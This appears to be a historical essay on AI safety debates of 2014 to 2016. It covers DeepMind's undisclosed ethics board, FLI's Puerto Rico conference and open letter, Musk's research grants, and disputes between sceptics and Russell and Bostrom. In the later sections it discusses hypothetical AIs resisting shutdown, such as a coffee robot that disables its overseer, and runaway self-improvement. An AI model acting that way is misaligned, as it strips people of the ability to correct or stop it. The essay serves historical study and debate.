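DeepMind and Google would not say who was on the board. *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (Mizroch, 2015), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that academics and journalists had asked repeatedly and learned nothing. Suleyman, a DeepMind founder, would not tell Mizroch how Google chose the members, how the board would work or what powers it would have. "We will make it public in due course," he said. Asked why Google was keeping it secret when so many people wanted openness, he said he completely agreed and replied, "That's what I said to Larry," implying that Larry Page was the obstacle to publishing the names.

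By early 2017 The Guardian had asked about the board several times and had received one answer on the record, Hassabis's comment about educating its members. A spokesperson now said that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that it took a long time to bring them up to date. This may well have been true, but it also implied that DeepMind had not finished assembling the board three years after the sale.

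Nick Bostrom defended the delay, telling The Guardian that because the board was meant to deal with long-term questions, setting it up well mattered more than setting it up quickly. He could not think of another small group that, when a large company bought it, had set up a mechanism to make sure the buyer used its inventions safely. His argument supports taking time to choose the members, but it does not explain why DeepMind could not name those it had already chosen.

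Hassabis said the members' names were kept secret because the board was internal and discussed confidential matters. But companies publish the names of their directors, who also discuss confidential matters. Google had recently appointed academics and Internet experts to advise it after a European court gave people the right to have some search results about themselves removed. It announced their names and held their meetings in public. Lucid.AI, a start-up in Texas, named the six members of its ethics board. DeepMind's board was meant to include people who were free to disagree with Google, and without the names nobody outside could tell whether it did.

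DeepMind took the opposite approach with its work for British hospitals. It set up a separate review panel, which first met in June 2016. The panel's members were publicly named, unpaid and free to speak, but they could not stop anything. Hodson reports that one of them, Mike Bracken, asked Suleyman to give the panel the authority of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of the incident. Hodson also reports that Bracken left in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, argued that members who could speak openly provided more radical governance than Bracken had expected. Google absorbed the health team in November 2018, and DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice. If Hodson's source is right, the ethics board could have stopped something very important,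 but outsiders could not find out whether it was in a fit state to do so.

### What the founders said in public

In early 2015 DeepMind's three founders contributed an essay to the online magazine Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), *General Purpose Learning Machines*, they said that they had long argued for taking the safety and ethics of AI very seriously. But they warned against getting carried away, writing that human-level AI was not imminent, that the "doomsday images" in the media were partly influenced by Hollywood, and that the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers" to solve. They expected this to give the field time to work through many subtle questions of safety.

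Legg co-wrote that essay. Four years earlier, he had told Kruel that human-level AI was as likely as not by 2028, only 13 years after the essay came out, and had ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. None of this contradicts the essay outright, and he may have been accommodating his co-authors' views. But a reader of Edge would have concluded that DeepMind's founders thought the alarm came mostly from films, even though one of them had been raising it in job interviews.

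Suleyman went further in June 2015, at a Bloomberg conference on machine learning in London. "On existential risk, our perspective is that it's become a real distraction," he said. He argued that it was overshadowing the core issues of ethics and safety, and that AI would be a tool whose abilities people control and limit, as they do with washing machines and tractors. Business Insider's *Google* reports that he spent several minutes on slides about impending natural disasters, which he considered more urgent. He also wanted people to think about food shortages, global warming and inequality.

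Newspapers made the speech sound harsher than it was. Mizroch's article opens by saying that Google's researchers thought it "preposterous" to talk about AI destroying us all, but in the quotation further down, Suleyman uses the word for the idea of spending time now on consciousness and robot rights. His best line, that people had stopped complaining that AI was a failure and started complaining that it was a success, was borrowed. DeepMind's founders had credited it to Peter Norvig of Google in their Edge essay.

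Even so, the speech is hard to reconcile with the deal. If AI was a tool like a washing machine, whose abilities people would limit as a matter of course, there was no need to hire senior barristers to settle who would control it, to have a board take charge of AGI, or to accept a lower price for one. Two months after the speech, Hassabis met Musk and Page at SpaceX to discuss the subject his co-founder had called a distraction.

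Part of the explanation may be that the founders disagreed. Suleyman was interested in social problems and may have wanted the board mainly to deal with privacy, weapons and the power of large companies. He said Google was hiring philosophers, economists and lawyers to work on ethics. It had only three or four so far, while DeepMind by then employed about 140 researchers. On this reading, Suleyman was sincere both times, and Legg was the founder who wanted protection from superintelligence.

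Commercial caution must also have played a part. Suleyman's job was to apply DeepMind's work to Google's products, and Business Insider noted his emphasis on improving Google's existing services. Hodson later reported that DeepMind was careful about what it published because it did not want the prospect of AGI to scare the public, and that its researchers needed layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. Before the sale, the founders had gained by telling investors and recruits that AGI was close and enormously important, but as Google employees they had more to lose from frightening people. Their public statements from these years are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was. The conditions they attached to the sale are better evidence, because the founders gave something up to get them.

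### A second attempt at independence

The founders evidently did not think the first arrangement was enough. After the SpaceX meeting they began talks with Google about making DeepMind a semi-independent company within Alphabet. Its board would have had members from DeepMind, members from Alphabet and independent members, who could have cast the deciding votes if the two companies disagreed. This would have been a stronger safeguard than the first, because a company's board can decide on budgets and research every year, without waiting for AGI. Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as Google's chief executive, refused. By then Google was using machine learning in image search, robotics and much else, so it would have been giving up control of something it needed. The founders had also lost their bargaining power. In 2013 Facebook had been offering to buy DeepMind too, but now Google owned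 it and the founders could not sell it to anyone else.

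## The Puerto Rico conference and Elon Musk's research grants

DeepMind's founders had raised the dangers of AI with Google privately. Later in 2014 the subject reached the newspapers, mostly through people who did not work on AI. Stephen Hawking published a warning with two fellow physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Hawking later said that full AI could end the human race. Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a line Android Authority quoted the next summer in *$7 million in grants awarded to projects that will stop an AI* (2015). He also called it humankind's "biggest existential threat", according to Futurism's *Elon Musk-backed Future of Life Institute gives out $7 million in funding*.

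Many AI researchers resented Hawking's and Musk's warnings. Neither man did AI research, and their best-known remarks gave the conclusion without the argument. Selman recalled that warnings from outside the field had struck the 2009 Asilomar panel as alarmist. Frightened politicians might also cut researchers' funding or regulate them badly. The press made matters worse by invoking *The Terminator*. When Musk gave money for research in January 2015, Engadget ran the headline *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015), referring to the murderous computer network in the films.

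The complaint about outsiders was only partly fair, because Russell was as much an insider as anyone. But he could not speak for the whole field, and research on the danger would become respectable only if many AI researchers asked for it themselves.

### Three days in San Juan

FLI, a volunteer organisation less than a year old with Tegmark as its president, set out to arrange this and held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind investor, had co-founded both FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) names him as a funder of the meeting.

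FLI kept journalists out to make the discussions "candid and constructive", according to its page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). It also applied the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. FLI's stricter version required the speaker's permission to pass on any talk or remark. A LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, says FLI did not make the conference public until it was over. The secrecy was sensible, since Horvitz and Selman had already seen the press turn a reassuring report into an alarming headline. But because of it, nearly everything known about the debates comes from the programme, some released slides and the organisers' own accounts.

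Five of the 11 members of the scientific organising committee worked for companies: DeepMind's three founders, Peter Norvig of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft. Even an AI researcher who thought the subject was nonsense would have found it hard to dismiss an invitation from them.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of roughly 75 conference participants. Eleven worked for Google, including four at DeepMind. The other seven included Ilya Sutskever, a prominent neural network researcher, Google's general counsel, a public-policy manager, and the head of executive communications for Google's research division. Google probably thought AI risk could become a legal and public-relations problem as well as a technical one. FHI and MIRI together had about as many people there as Google.

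The list included Musk, both founders of Vicarious, and two people from Founders Fund, one of them Nosek. Most of the rest were academics in computer science, economics, law and philosophy. The booklet has no biography of anyone then working for Facebook, Baidu, IBM or Microsoft, and Horvitz does not appear in it. The companies represented were therefore mostly Google and firms linked to DeepMind's early investors, and somebody at these companies already took AI risk seriously.

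The first morning had one overview talk each on law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future of AI, and the afternoon session was about jobs and the economy. On the second morning Hassabis, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell spoke about how and when people might create human-level AI. The organisers told them in the programme to leave machines' goals and ethics until the afternoon. This let company researchers describe what they were building before the debate turned to whether it was dangerous. The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and a panel of Legg, Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Murray Shanahan. Hanson, who had long argued with Yudkowsky about this subject, was on the economics panel instead. The last morning dealt with law. The organisers wrote that if self-driving cars halved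 the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved.

Most of the AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to a text published by Pressenza, which does not give the number who answered. Legg had thought AI risk would stay on the fringe until people believed something like this, and many people in San Juan apparently did.

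### A letter almost anyone could sign

FLI published an open letter within days of the conference. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when AI Magazine printed it at the end of the year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and FLI's page for the letter now shows 11,251.

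The letter is short and cheerful. It says that AI is progressing steadily, that the benefits could be huge, and that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". It therefore calls for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and says useful projects could begin at once. It comes closest to a warning in the phrase "potential pitfalls", and does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

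The open letter's central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An engineer working on self-driving cars could take this to mean that the car should not hit anyone, while Yudkowsky would have taken it to describe the whole problem of Friendly AI. The word "beneficial" covered still more, including unemployment and the law. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 50% and someone who put it at zero could both sign honestly, and some signatories continued to deny that there was any danger.

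*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the longer document that accompanied the letter, has the same ambiguity. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI later published it as an article. It covers technical questions such as whether a system meets its specification, whether the specification is what people really want, whether an intruder can tamper with the system, and whether people can still correct it once it is running. These questions matter both to carmakers and to people worried about superintelligence. Answering one does not settle the others, since engineers might prove that Omohundro's chess robot maximises its wins exactly as specified and still be unable to switch it off.

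The wording attracted many prominent signatories from industry. Besides the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, the early signatories included Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory; Geoffrey Hinton and Norvig of Google; Horvitz and Christopher Bishop of Microsoft; and Guruduth Banavar, an IBM vice-president. Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Nobody from Baidu is on the list that AI Magazine printed. The magazine's catalogue credits the letter to Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), a group of ten that includes six company employees, but these are the first ten signatories in order, so the credit is poor evidence that company researchers wrote the text.

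Signing did not commit anyone to specific actions, such as slowing down, spending a share of their budgets on safety, or letting outsiders inspect their work. The signatories signed as individuals, and their employers promised nothing. Suleyman, who signed in January, therefore broke no commitment when he told an audience in June that existential risk had become a distraction.

The letter had to be mild to get so many signatures, and the compromise was probably worthwhile. A letter warning of extinction would have attracted the people who already believed it and confirmed everyone else's suspicions. Press coverage was a problem even for the mild version, as in Gizmodo's *Prominent scientists sign letter of warning about AI*. But a reader who saw both LeCun's and Yudkowsky's signatures could easily conclude, wrongly, that they agreed about the danger.

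### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January Musk announced that he would give FLI $10m for research on keeping AI beneficial. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and adding that he agreed with them. This is a generous reading of the letter, and it implies that Musk was following the researchers, though he had been frightened of AI for longer than most of the signatories. The person who posted the *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* to an online forum cited Bostrom's book as part of Musk's motive. Still, the letter let Musk present himself as backing the experts, many of whom had resented being lectured by him.

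FLI asked for initial proposals of 300 to 1,000 words by 1 March. The first round was open only to people at universities and other non-profit institutions. Projects could last up to three years, and Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6m. Kumar counted nearly 300 applicants, while the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives "over 300".

The Open Philanthropy Project, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It explained its reasons and its complaints in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Musk's money had to go out evenly, $2m a year for three years. If the reviewers chose many one-year projects, they would run out of money in the first year and have some left over in the third. Open Philanthropy's share had no such restriction, and its staff persuaded some applicants to spread their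 work over more years.

On 1 July FLI announced 37 grants totalling about $7m and said it would keep the remaining $4m for whatever looked most promising later. (Its page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists the total as $6.5m.) Tegmark told Malay Mail (2015) that all previous investment had gone into making systems more intelligent.

The largest grant, $1.5m or more than a fifth of the total, went to FHI and CSER for a joint research centre on AI policy. The other 36 averaged roughly $150,000. The grant sizes below come from the list in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, with two exceptions. The figure for the weapons study comes from Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, and the figure for Grace's project comes from Grace (2015), *New funding for AI Impacts*.

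| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford, jointly with Cambridge | Centre for AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Responsible development of autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of AI weapons | $136,000 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Rationality skills for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | Summer programme in rationality and cognition | $88,050 |
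| Moshe Vardi, Rice | AI and the future of work | $69,000 |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Forecasting, for one year | $49,310 |

The grants were small. All 37 together came to about 1% of what Google had paid for DeepMind. Grace's grant and a smaller one from FHI paid for a part-time researcher. The University of Oxford wrote in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the centre grant, about £1m shared with Cambridge, would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI.

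FLI had deliberately pushed budgets down by telling finalists that a $250,000 project had a much better chance of funding than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still. This helped it fund many people, but Open Philanthropy thought it might have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and that this might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. That was a serious gap because deep learning was the main method Google, Facebook and DeepMind were pursuing.

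The research subjects were as mixed as the letter's wording. Thomas Dietterich, president of AAAI, wanted systems to detect situations their designers had not foreseen, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Peter Asaro studied who is liable when an autonomous machine does harm. Other projects concerned superintelligence. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI worked on keeping such a system's interests in line with human ones, and Seth Baum planned to map the steps by which people might build one and estimate how likely each step was.

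Several projects started from existing methods but were meant to apply to much more capable machines. Owain Evans wanted software to infer what people value from their choices. Existing algorithms assumed that people choose perfectly, so a program observing someone procrastinate would infer that he preferred not to finish his work. Evans proposed to allow for such lapses and to investigate whether a machine could learn all human values this way. If it could, that would bear directly on Bostrom's paperclip problem, but the work would have been worth doing just to improve an ordinary shopping assistant.

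Of the first ten projects in alphabetical order, three were clearly about superintelligence, four did not depend on believing in it, and three fell in between. Long-term work had a larger share of the money than of the projects, because Bostrom's centre received such a large grant.

Companies could not apply for the grants. This was reasonable, since Google could pay for its own safety research and a charity should not subsidise it. But it meant Musk's money mostly funded researchers who would have to persuade companies to use their work. If Legg was right that safety work needed a concrete understanding of AGI, the people most likely to gain that understanding were now at DeepMind and Google, which the programme excluded.

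### Whether the money opened the field or closed it

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) calls the conference a landmark. He argues that experts have the most influence when they are fairly united and take up a new, technical issue before politicians and officials have settled how to talk about it. In his view, activism in 2015 shaped the terms of the debate about safe and beneficial AI, and governments later used those terms in their national strategies. He adds that AI researchers have unusual power over their employers because so few people can replace them. The signatories of the 2015 letter did not use this power, since none of them threatened to leave. Belfield was not a neutral judge, because he worked at CSER, which had supported the conference and shared the largest grant.

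Independent evidence supports part of his claim, and some of it appears in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). A director at the National Science Foundation, the American government's research funder, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including wording like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the grants. A past president of AAAI, the president of IJCAI and Dietterich all accepted money from the programme Musk paid for, which would have been awkward for them if their colleagues still thought the subject disreputable.

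Counting papers can mislead, however. Open Philanthropy had grown more worried that some researchers described the work they were already doing as safety research to get a grant. It thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and unlikely to have happened without a grant, but it had not studied any of them in depth. Because Open Philanthropy was assessing its own spending, its doubts are more credible than its praise.

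Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give a more critical account of how such money works in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, have merged into one community with its own web forums, career advice, forecasts, papers and prizes. Its members share moral convictions as well as methods, and donors have helped them bring both into universities, companies and government. The introduction to the same journal issue went further, claiming that what computer scientists can publish appears "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

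The 2015 grants fit this account in some ways. Dewey helped run the competition while working at FHI, which won a share of the largest grant, and he later joined Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, pressed for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. It also counted eight grants to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.

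But a closed circle would not have given so much to outsiders. Lawyers, economists and roboticists won grants for work that did not require them to believe in superintelligence, and some academics relabelled old projects, which suggests that they took the money without much interest in the donors' ideas. The main example of large donations in Ahmed and colleagues' introduction is the FTX Future Fund of 2022, which was much richer and came after the community had grown. Transformer's more recent *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built an intellectual ecosystem apart from academia. The 2015 competition was an attempt to do the opposite by paying established academics to take up the subject.

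The donors influenced the field more by deciding that this research should exist, and by choosing who selected the grant recipients, than through what the recipients concluded. Musk's fear of AI had created a field faster than normal academic funding would have. The grants usefully corrected a system that had ignored the danger if his fear was well founded, and diverted some good researchers but did little harm if it was not.

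The companies had made few sacrifices. Their leading researchers had signed a letter asking for more research, and Musk had paid academics to do it. Within the first year of the grants, he was also funding OpenAI, a laboratory he co-founded.

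## Research leaders who rejected the warnings

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, signed FLI's open letter in January 2015 but did not think AI was about to endanger anyone. Andrew Ng was more dismissive. He had taught at Stanford and helped create Google's deep learning project before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu (Harris, 2015, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*). Ray Kurzweil, who now worked at Google, also told the public not to be afraid. So did Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, whose small company Numenta aimed to build intelligent machines by working out how the brain's neocortex works.

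All four men built AI for a living, unlike Hawking and Musk, and journalists quoted Ng and LeCun in particular as the real experts. Between them, the four claimed that AGI was far off, that it would not be hostile, that people would fix its problems as they arose, and that alarm itself did harm. Someone can believe any one of these claims without the others, and the four men disagreed with each other. Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, while Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) reports that Hawkins told a Silicon Valley audience that reverse engineering the cortex would take less than five years, which, if right, would undermine Ng's reassurance.

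### How far off AGI was

Ng made his best-known remark in February 2015, in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that people may colonise Mars one day, and pollution may then kill some of them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again in a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) wrote up. Dario Amodei, who worked for Ng at Baidu in 2015, was much more worried about AI risk than Ng was.

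Ng cited machine translation as evidence for his view. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had by then been trained on nearly every text that existed in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that deep learning was very good at only one thing: learning to turn an input into an output, such as a picture into a caption. Nobody had yet worked out how a program should use the passage of time in a video, which he suspected was important to how animals learn to see.

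LeCun was less definite about dates. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he said intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time", but that AI researchers had long underestimated the difficulty. He compared research to driving in thick fog. Researchers who find a new technique think they are on a motorway, and cannot see that they are in a car park with a brick wall at the far end. He said this had happened with earlier neural networks and rule-based systems, and thought it might happen with deep learning.

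Stuart Russell answered people who saw no risk from AI for centuries with an example from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms. Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that a leading researcher's confidence about his own field may be worth very little. LeCun's fog analogy leads to the same conclusion, because a driver who cannot see the wall cannot see the destination either and may be closer to it than he thinks. Rutherford's mistake does not show that AGI was near, and plenty of experts have been right to call something distant.

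Bostrom's argument did not depend on when superintelligence would arrive. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe made this point in 2016 in reply to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had polled his colleagues and concluded that experts saw no threat. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that Bostrom's book was influential because it explained why a superintelligence might do enormous harm and why people should start work on the problem well beforehand, and that Etzioni had not addressed this explanation. Bostrom expected human-level AI significantly later than the average respondent to his own survey did.

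Russell also replied to the Mars comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Overpopulation would develop slowly, giving the colonists decades to notice it, but lack of air would kill the first people to arrive. By choosing overpopulation, Ng had assumed that the danger from AI would develop slowly too, which was the point in dispute.

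He had a stronger argument when he said he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Legg, who was far more frightened, had told Kruel much the same in 2011. The FLI grants partly answered this objection, since 37 teams had found research to do, though nobody knew in 2015 whether any of it would help with a superintelligence.

Russell won the argument over whether a distant danger is worth any work at all. LeCun conceded the point when asked to clarify his views, saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far in the future, people still had to think about it and design precautions. The argument about dates was still open, but later progress has weakened Ng's evidence. Programs now translate between English and Chinese very competently. Hawkins, who does not admire chatbots, said in Jiemian News' *AI will not destroy humanity* that the recent advances came mostly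 from very large datasets and not from fundamentally new algorithms, which is nearly the opposite of what Ng had predicted. Ng was probably right that people learn differently, since the programs still need vastly more text than a child does, but he was wrong to infer that AI could not get much further without learning as people do.

### Whether a machine would be hostile

Ng often spoke of "evil" AI and "killer robots". He told Garling that intelligence and sentience were very different, and that software was gaining intelligence but not sentience. In the Splinter interview he said he saw no path from the programs he worked on to ones that turned evil.

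This answers the films but not Omohundro, whose chess robot resists being switched off without being evil or conscious. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, came across an expert who said superintelligence was no great risk because smart computers would not create their own goals. In his post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he complained that anyone who had read Bostrom would know this was exactly the problem, because the machine would keep the wrong goal that people had given it.

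LeCun argued that a drive to dominate is separate from intelligence. In his view, people fight over territory and status because evolution gave them those urges, and a machine would have them only if engineers built them in. Engineers choose a machine's goals, so they could choose safe ones. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports his argument, since it allows a very intelligent machine to have a harmless goal.

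Russell replied that it is hard to write a harmless goal. He described the problem in general terms on the website Edge in November 2014. If a machine's objective includes only some of the variables in a problem, the machine will often push the others to extreme values when that improves the ones included. For example, a program might have to run a power station as cheaply as possible while meeting demand. Its objective includes cost and output but not the temperature of the river that cools the plant. If hotter water saves money, the program will heat the river even if that kills the fish. A designer can add the river's temperature to the objective, but then has to think of everything else that people care about as well.

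Russell and LeCun argued about this directly on Facebook in 2019. Russell imagined a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee, that a human might switch off, and that has a button to disable the human. The robot's best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build such a robot without safeguards in its objective, and that it would have no reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee.

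LeCun is right that any competent engineer would fix the coffee robot. But the fix works because the flaw is obvious, and Bostrom's million-paperclip machine was meant to show how a flaw can survive a sensible-looking safeguard. By then, LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether engineers can write a goal, with safeguards, that stays safe when a machine much cleverer than they are pursues it. Neither was arguing about hostile machines, which the warnings had never required. Neither had settled whether engineers can write such a goal, and Russell was himself working on designs in which the machine stays uncertain about what people want.

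### Whether there would be time to fix things

Kurzweil agreed that AI might be an existential threat. In *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, published in Time in December 2014, he wrote that humanity had lived with such threats since the 1950s, when he sheltered under his school desk in civil-defence drills. His reasons for optimism were mostly about society. He wrote that AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people with telephones and computers, unlike in films where one or two groups fight over it, and that it would make nearly all of them more capable. He also argued that people had become far less violent, citing Steven Pinker on the rate of death in war, which had fallen by a factor of hundreds in six centuries. He expected AI to become safer as social institutions improved, with help from technical measures such as encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use.

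His main precedent was the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, where biologists drew up guidelines. He wrote that there had been no significant problems in the 39 years since. He thought AI was a couple of decades behind biotechnology, so there was time to draw up guidelines for it too.

Kurzweil's example supports Russell's position. The biologists met while their research was under a moratorium, before anyone had come to harm, and resumed it after agreeing on rules. Kurzweil used the case to calm people who were asking for something milder than a moratorium. LeCun similarly offered reassurance by pointing to the bioethics panels that existed before genetic engineering was in wide use.

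Bostrom replied that people might not get to learn from their mistakes. "We will only get one chance," he wrote in *Superintelligence*, and The Fiscal Times' *2029* contrasted this line with Kurzweil's forecast. Business Insider's *KURZWEIL* used another passage from the book, in which Bostrom compares progress in AI to a train that may not stop, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station". If machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the billions of people with AI on their phones have no time to adapt, and no one can match whoever runs the first such machine. Kurzweil had described AI as a tool that people hold, but he did not say what would happen if it resisted them.

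In December 2014 Hawkins said that AI was not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate was. In an essay for the technology site Recode in March 2015, he denied that there would be an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence comes from learning about the world, which takes time, and that even a larger or faster artificial brain would know nothing until it had been trained.

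Bostrom defined the speed at which a system improves as the effort and skill going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, every gain in its ability also adds to the effort. If the difficulty then stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in step with ability, ability grows at a steady rate. Hawkins was in effect saying that the difficulty is high and stays high.

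Hawkins may be right, but slow learning is not enough to prove it. Each person has to start from nothing, but an engineer can copy a trained program in minutes, so a machine needs to learn something only once. It can also read what people have already written. Hawkins's point is stronger for knowledge that nobody has yet, because a machine must run experiments to get it, and thinking faster does not speed up a chemical reaction.

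Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, took Hawkins's worry about self-replication further. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), he rejected the idea that an AI chain reaction would start once enough intelligence gathered in one place. An explosion would require a system to experiment on the world, discover structures that make hard problems simpler, design new algorithms, and give those algorithms the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He knew of no system that had done this, and he thought only the last step was dangerous. He agreed with Hawkins about where the danger lay, but he could not rule out an explosion, and he wanted people to take care never to allow that step. Hawkins seems to have assumed they wouldn't allow it. That assumption is reasonable for robots, which need factories, but much less so for software, which can spread to any computer that will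 run it.

Nobody settled this exchange. It is the most important one because, if AI improves gradually, Kurzweil's optimism is sensible and Ng's refusal to start early does much less harm.

### Whether alarm did harm

Ng thought that talk of killer robots took attention away from unemployment. At a conference in January 2015 he said that widespread unemployment was the worst case for AI, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). He told Garling that self-driving vehicles might affect the jobs of 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States. Later he accused other AI researchers of using talk of evil robots to whitewash the problem of jobs. The charge is awkward to apply to Bostrom, who had no products to protect, but it could fit a company that would rather discuss science fiction than redundancies. Ng was also candid in raising the issue,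 since his own research as Baidu's chief scientist might put the drivers out of work.

LeCun worried that hype would lead to funding cuts. "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," he wrote in 2013. Governments and companies had cut AI budgets when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and a public that expected a superintelligence, good or bad, would eventually be disappointed.

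The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, shared his impatience. It gave an annual Luddite Award to whoever had done most to hold back innovation. In December ITIF (2015) nominated ten candidates, including "alarmists" such as Musk and Hawking "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The list also included campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and states that limited automatic number-plate readers. In January ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of a public vote. It conceded that hardly anyone had invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research, but held that his talk of "summoning the demon" did more to set the field back.

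An open vote of this kind is weak evidence of public opinion, but it does show that one respectable pro-technology lobby saw a call for safety research and a limit on police cameras as examples of the same vice. Critics objected at once. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published in the computer scientists' magazine Ubiquity, called the awards dumb. The 2014 prize had gone to states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, but a year later the awards criticized Musk himself.

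Russell and Dafoe compared the complaint about alarm to telling nuclear engineers not to mention meltdowns because nuclear power might one day be cheap. Later events support them on funding. Companies were spending far more on AI a decade after the warnings than before them, and Musk had paid for research because of his fears. Ng's point about attention is harder to judge, because nobody can say what newspapers would have printed instead. But people could study the effect of AI on jobs as well as the risk of losing control of it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Moshe Vardi a grant for work on AI and jobs, and Dietterich and Horvitz called for research on both automation and losing control of AI in the same article. FLI's *MIRI News October 2015* (2015) reproduces the passage.

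### Alexander's list

By the spring of 2015, several journalists had written that real AI researchers were not worried, repeatedly quoting Ng and LeCun as evidence. Alexander responded that May with a list of researchers. To be included, a researcher had to be a professor with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a large company, and had to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or an extreme risk from superintelligence. Krakovna (2015) shared the list with FLI's readers within days in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*.

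The list includes ten living people, as well as Good and Alan Turing. Russell and Legg are among them, along with Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, who had told the Puerto Rico conference that AIs "will not be under our control". The most surprising name is David McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on AI risk in Horvitz's panel of 2009. Despite the panel's general scepticism, he thought it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves, and called that an "incredibly dangerous scenario". This is the best evidence that the panel's summary left out a view that at least one important member held.

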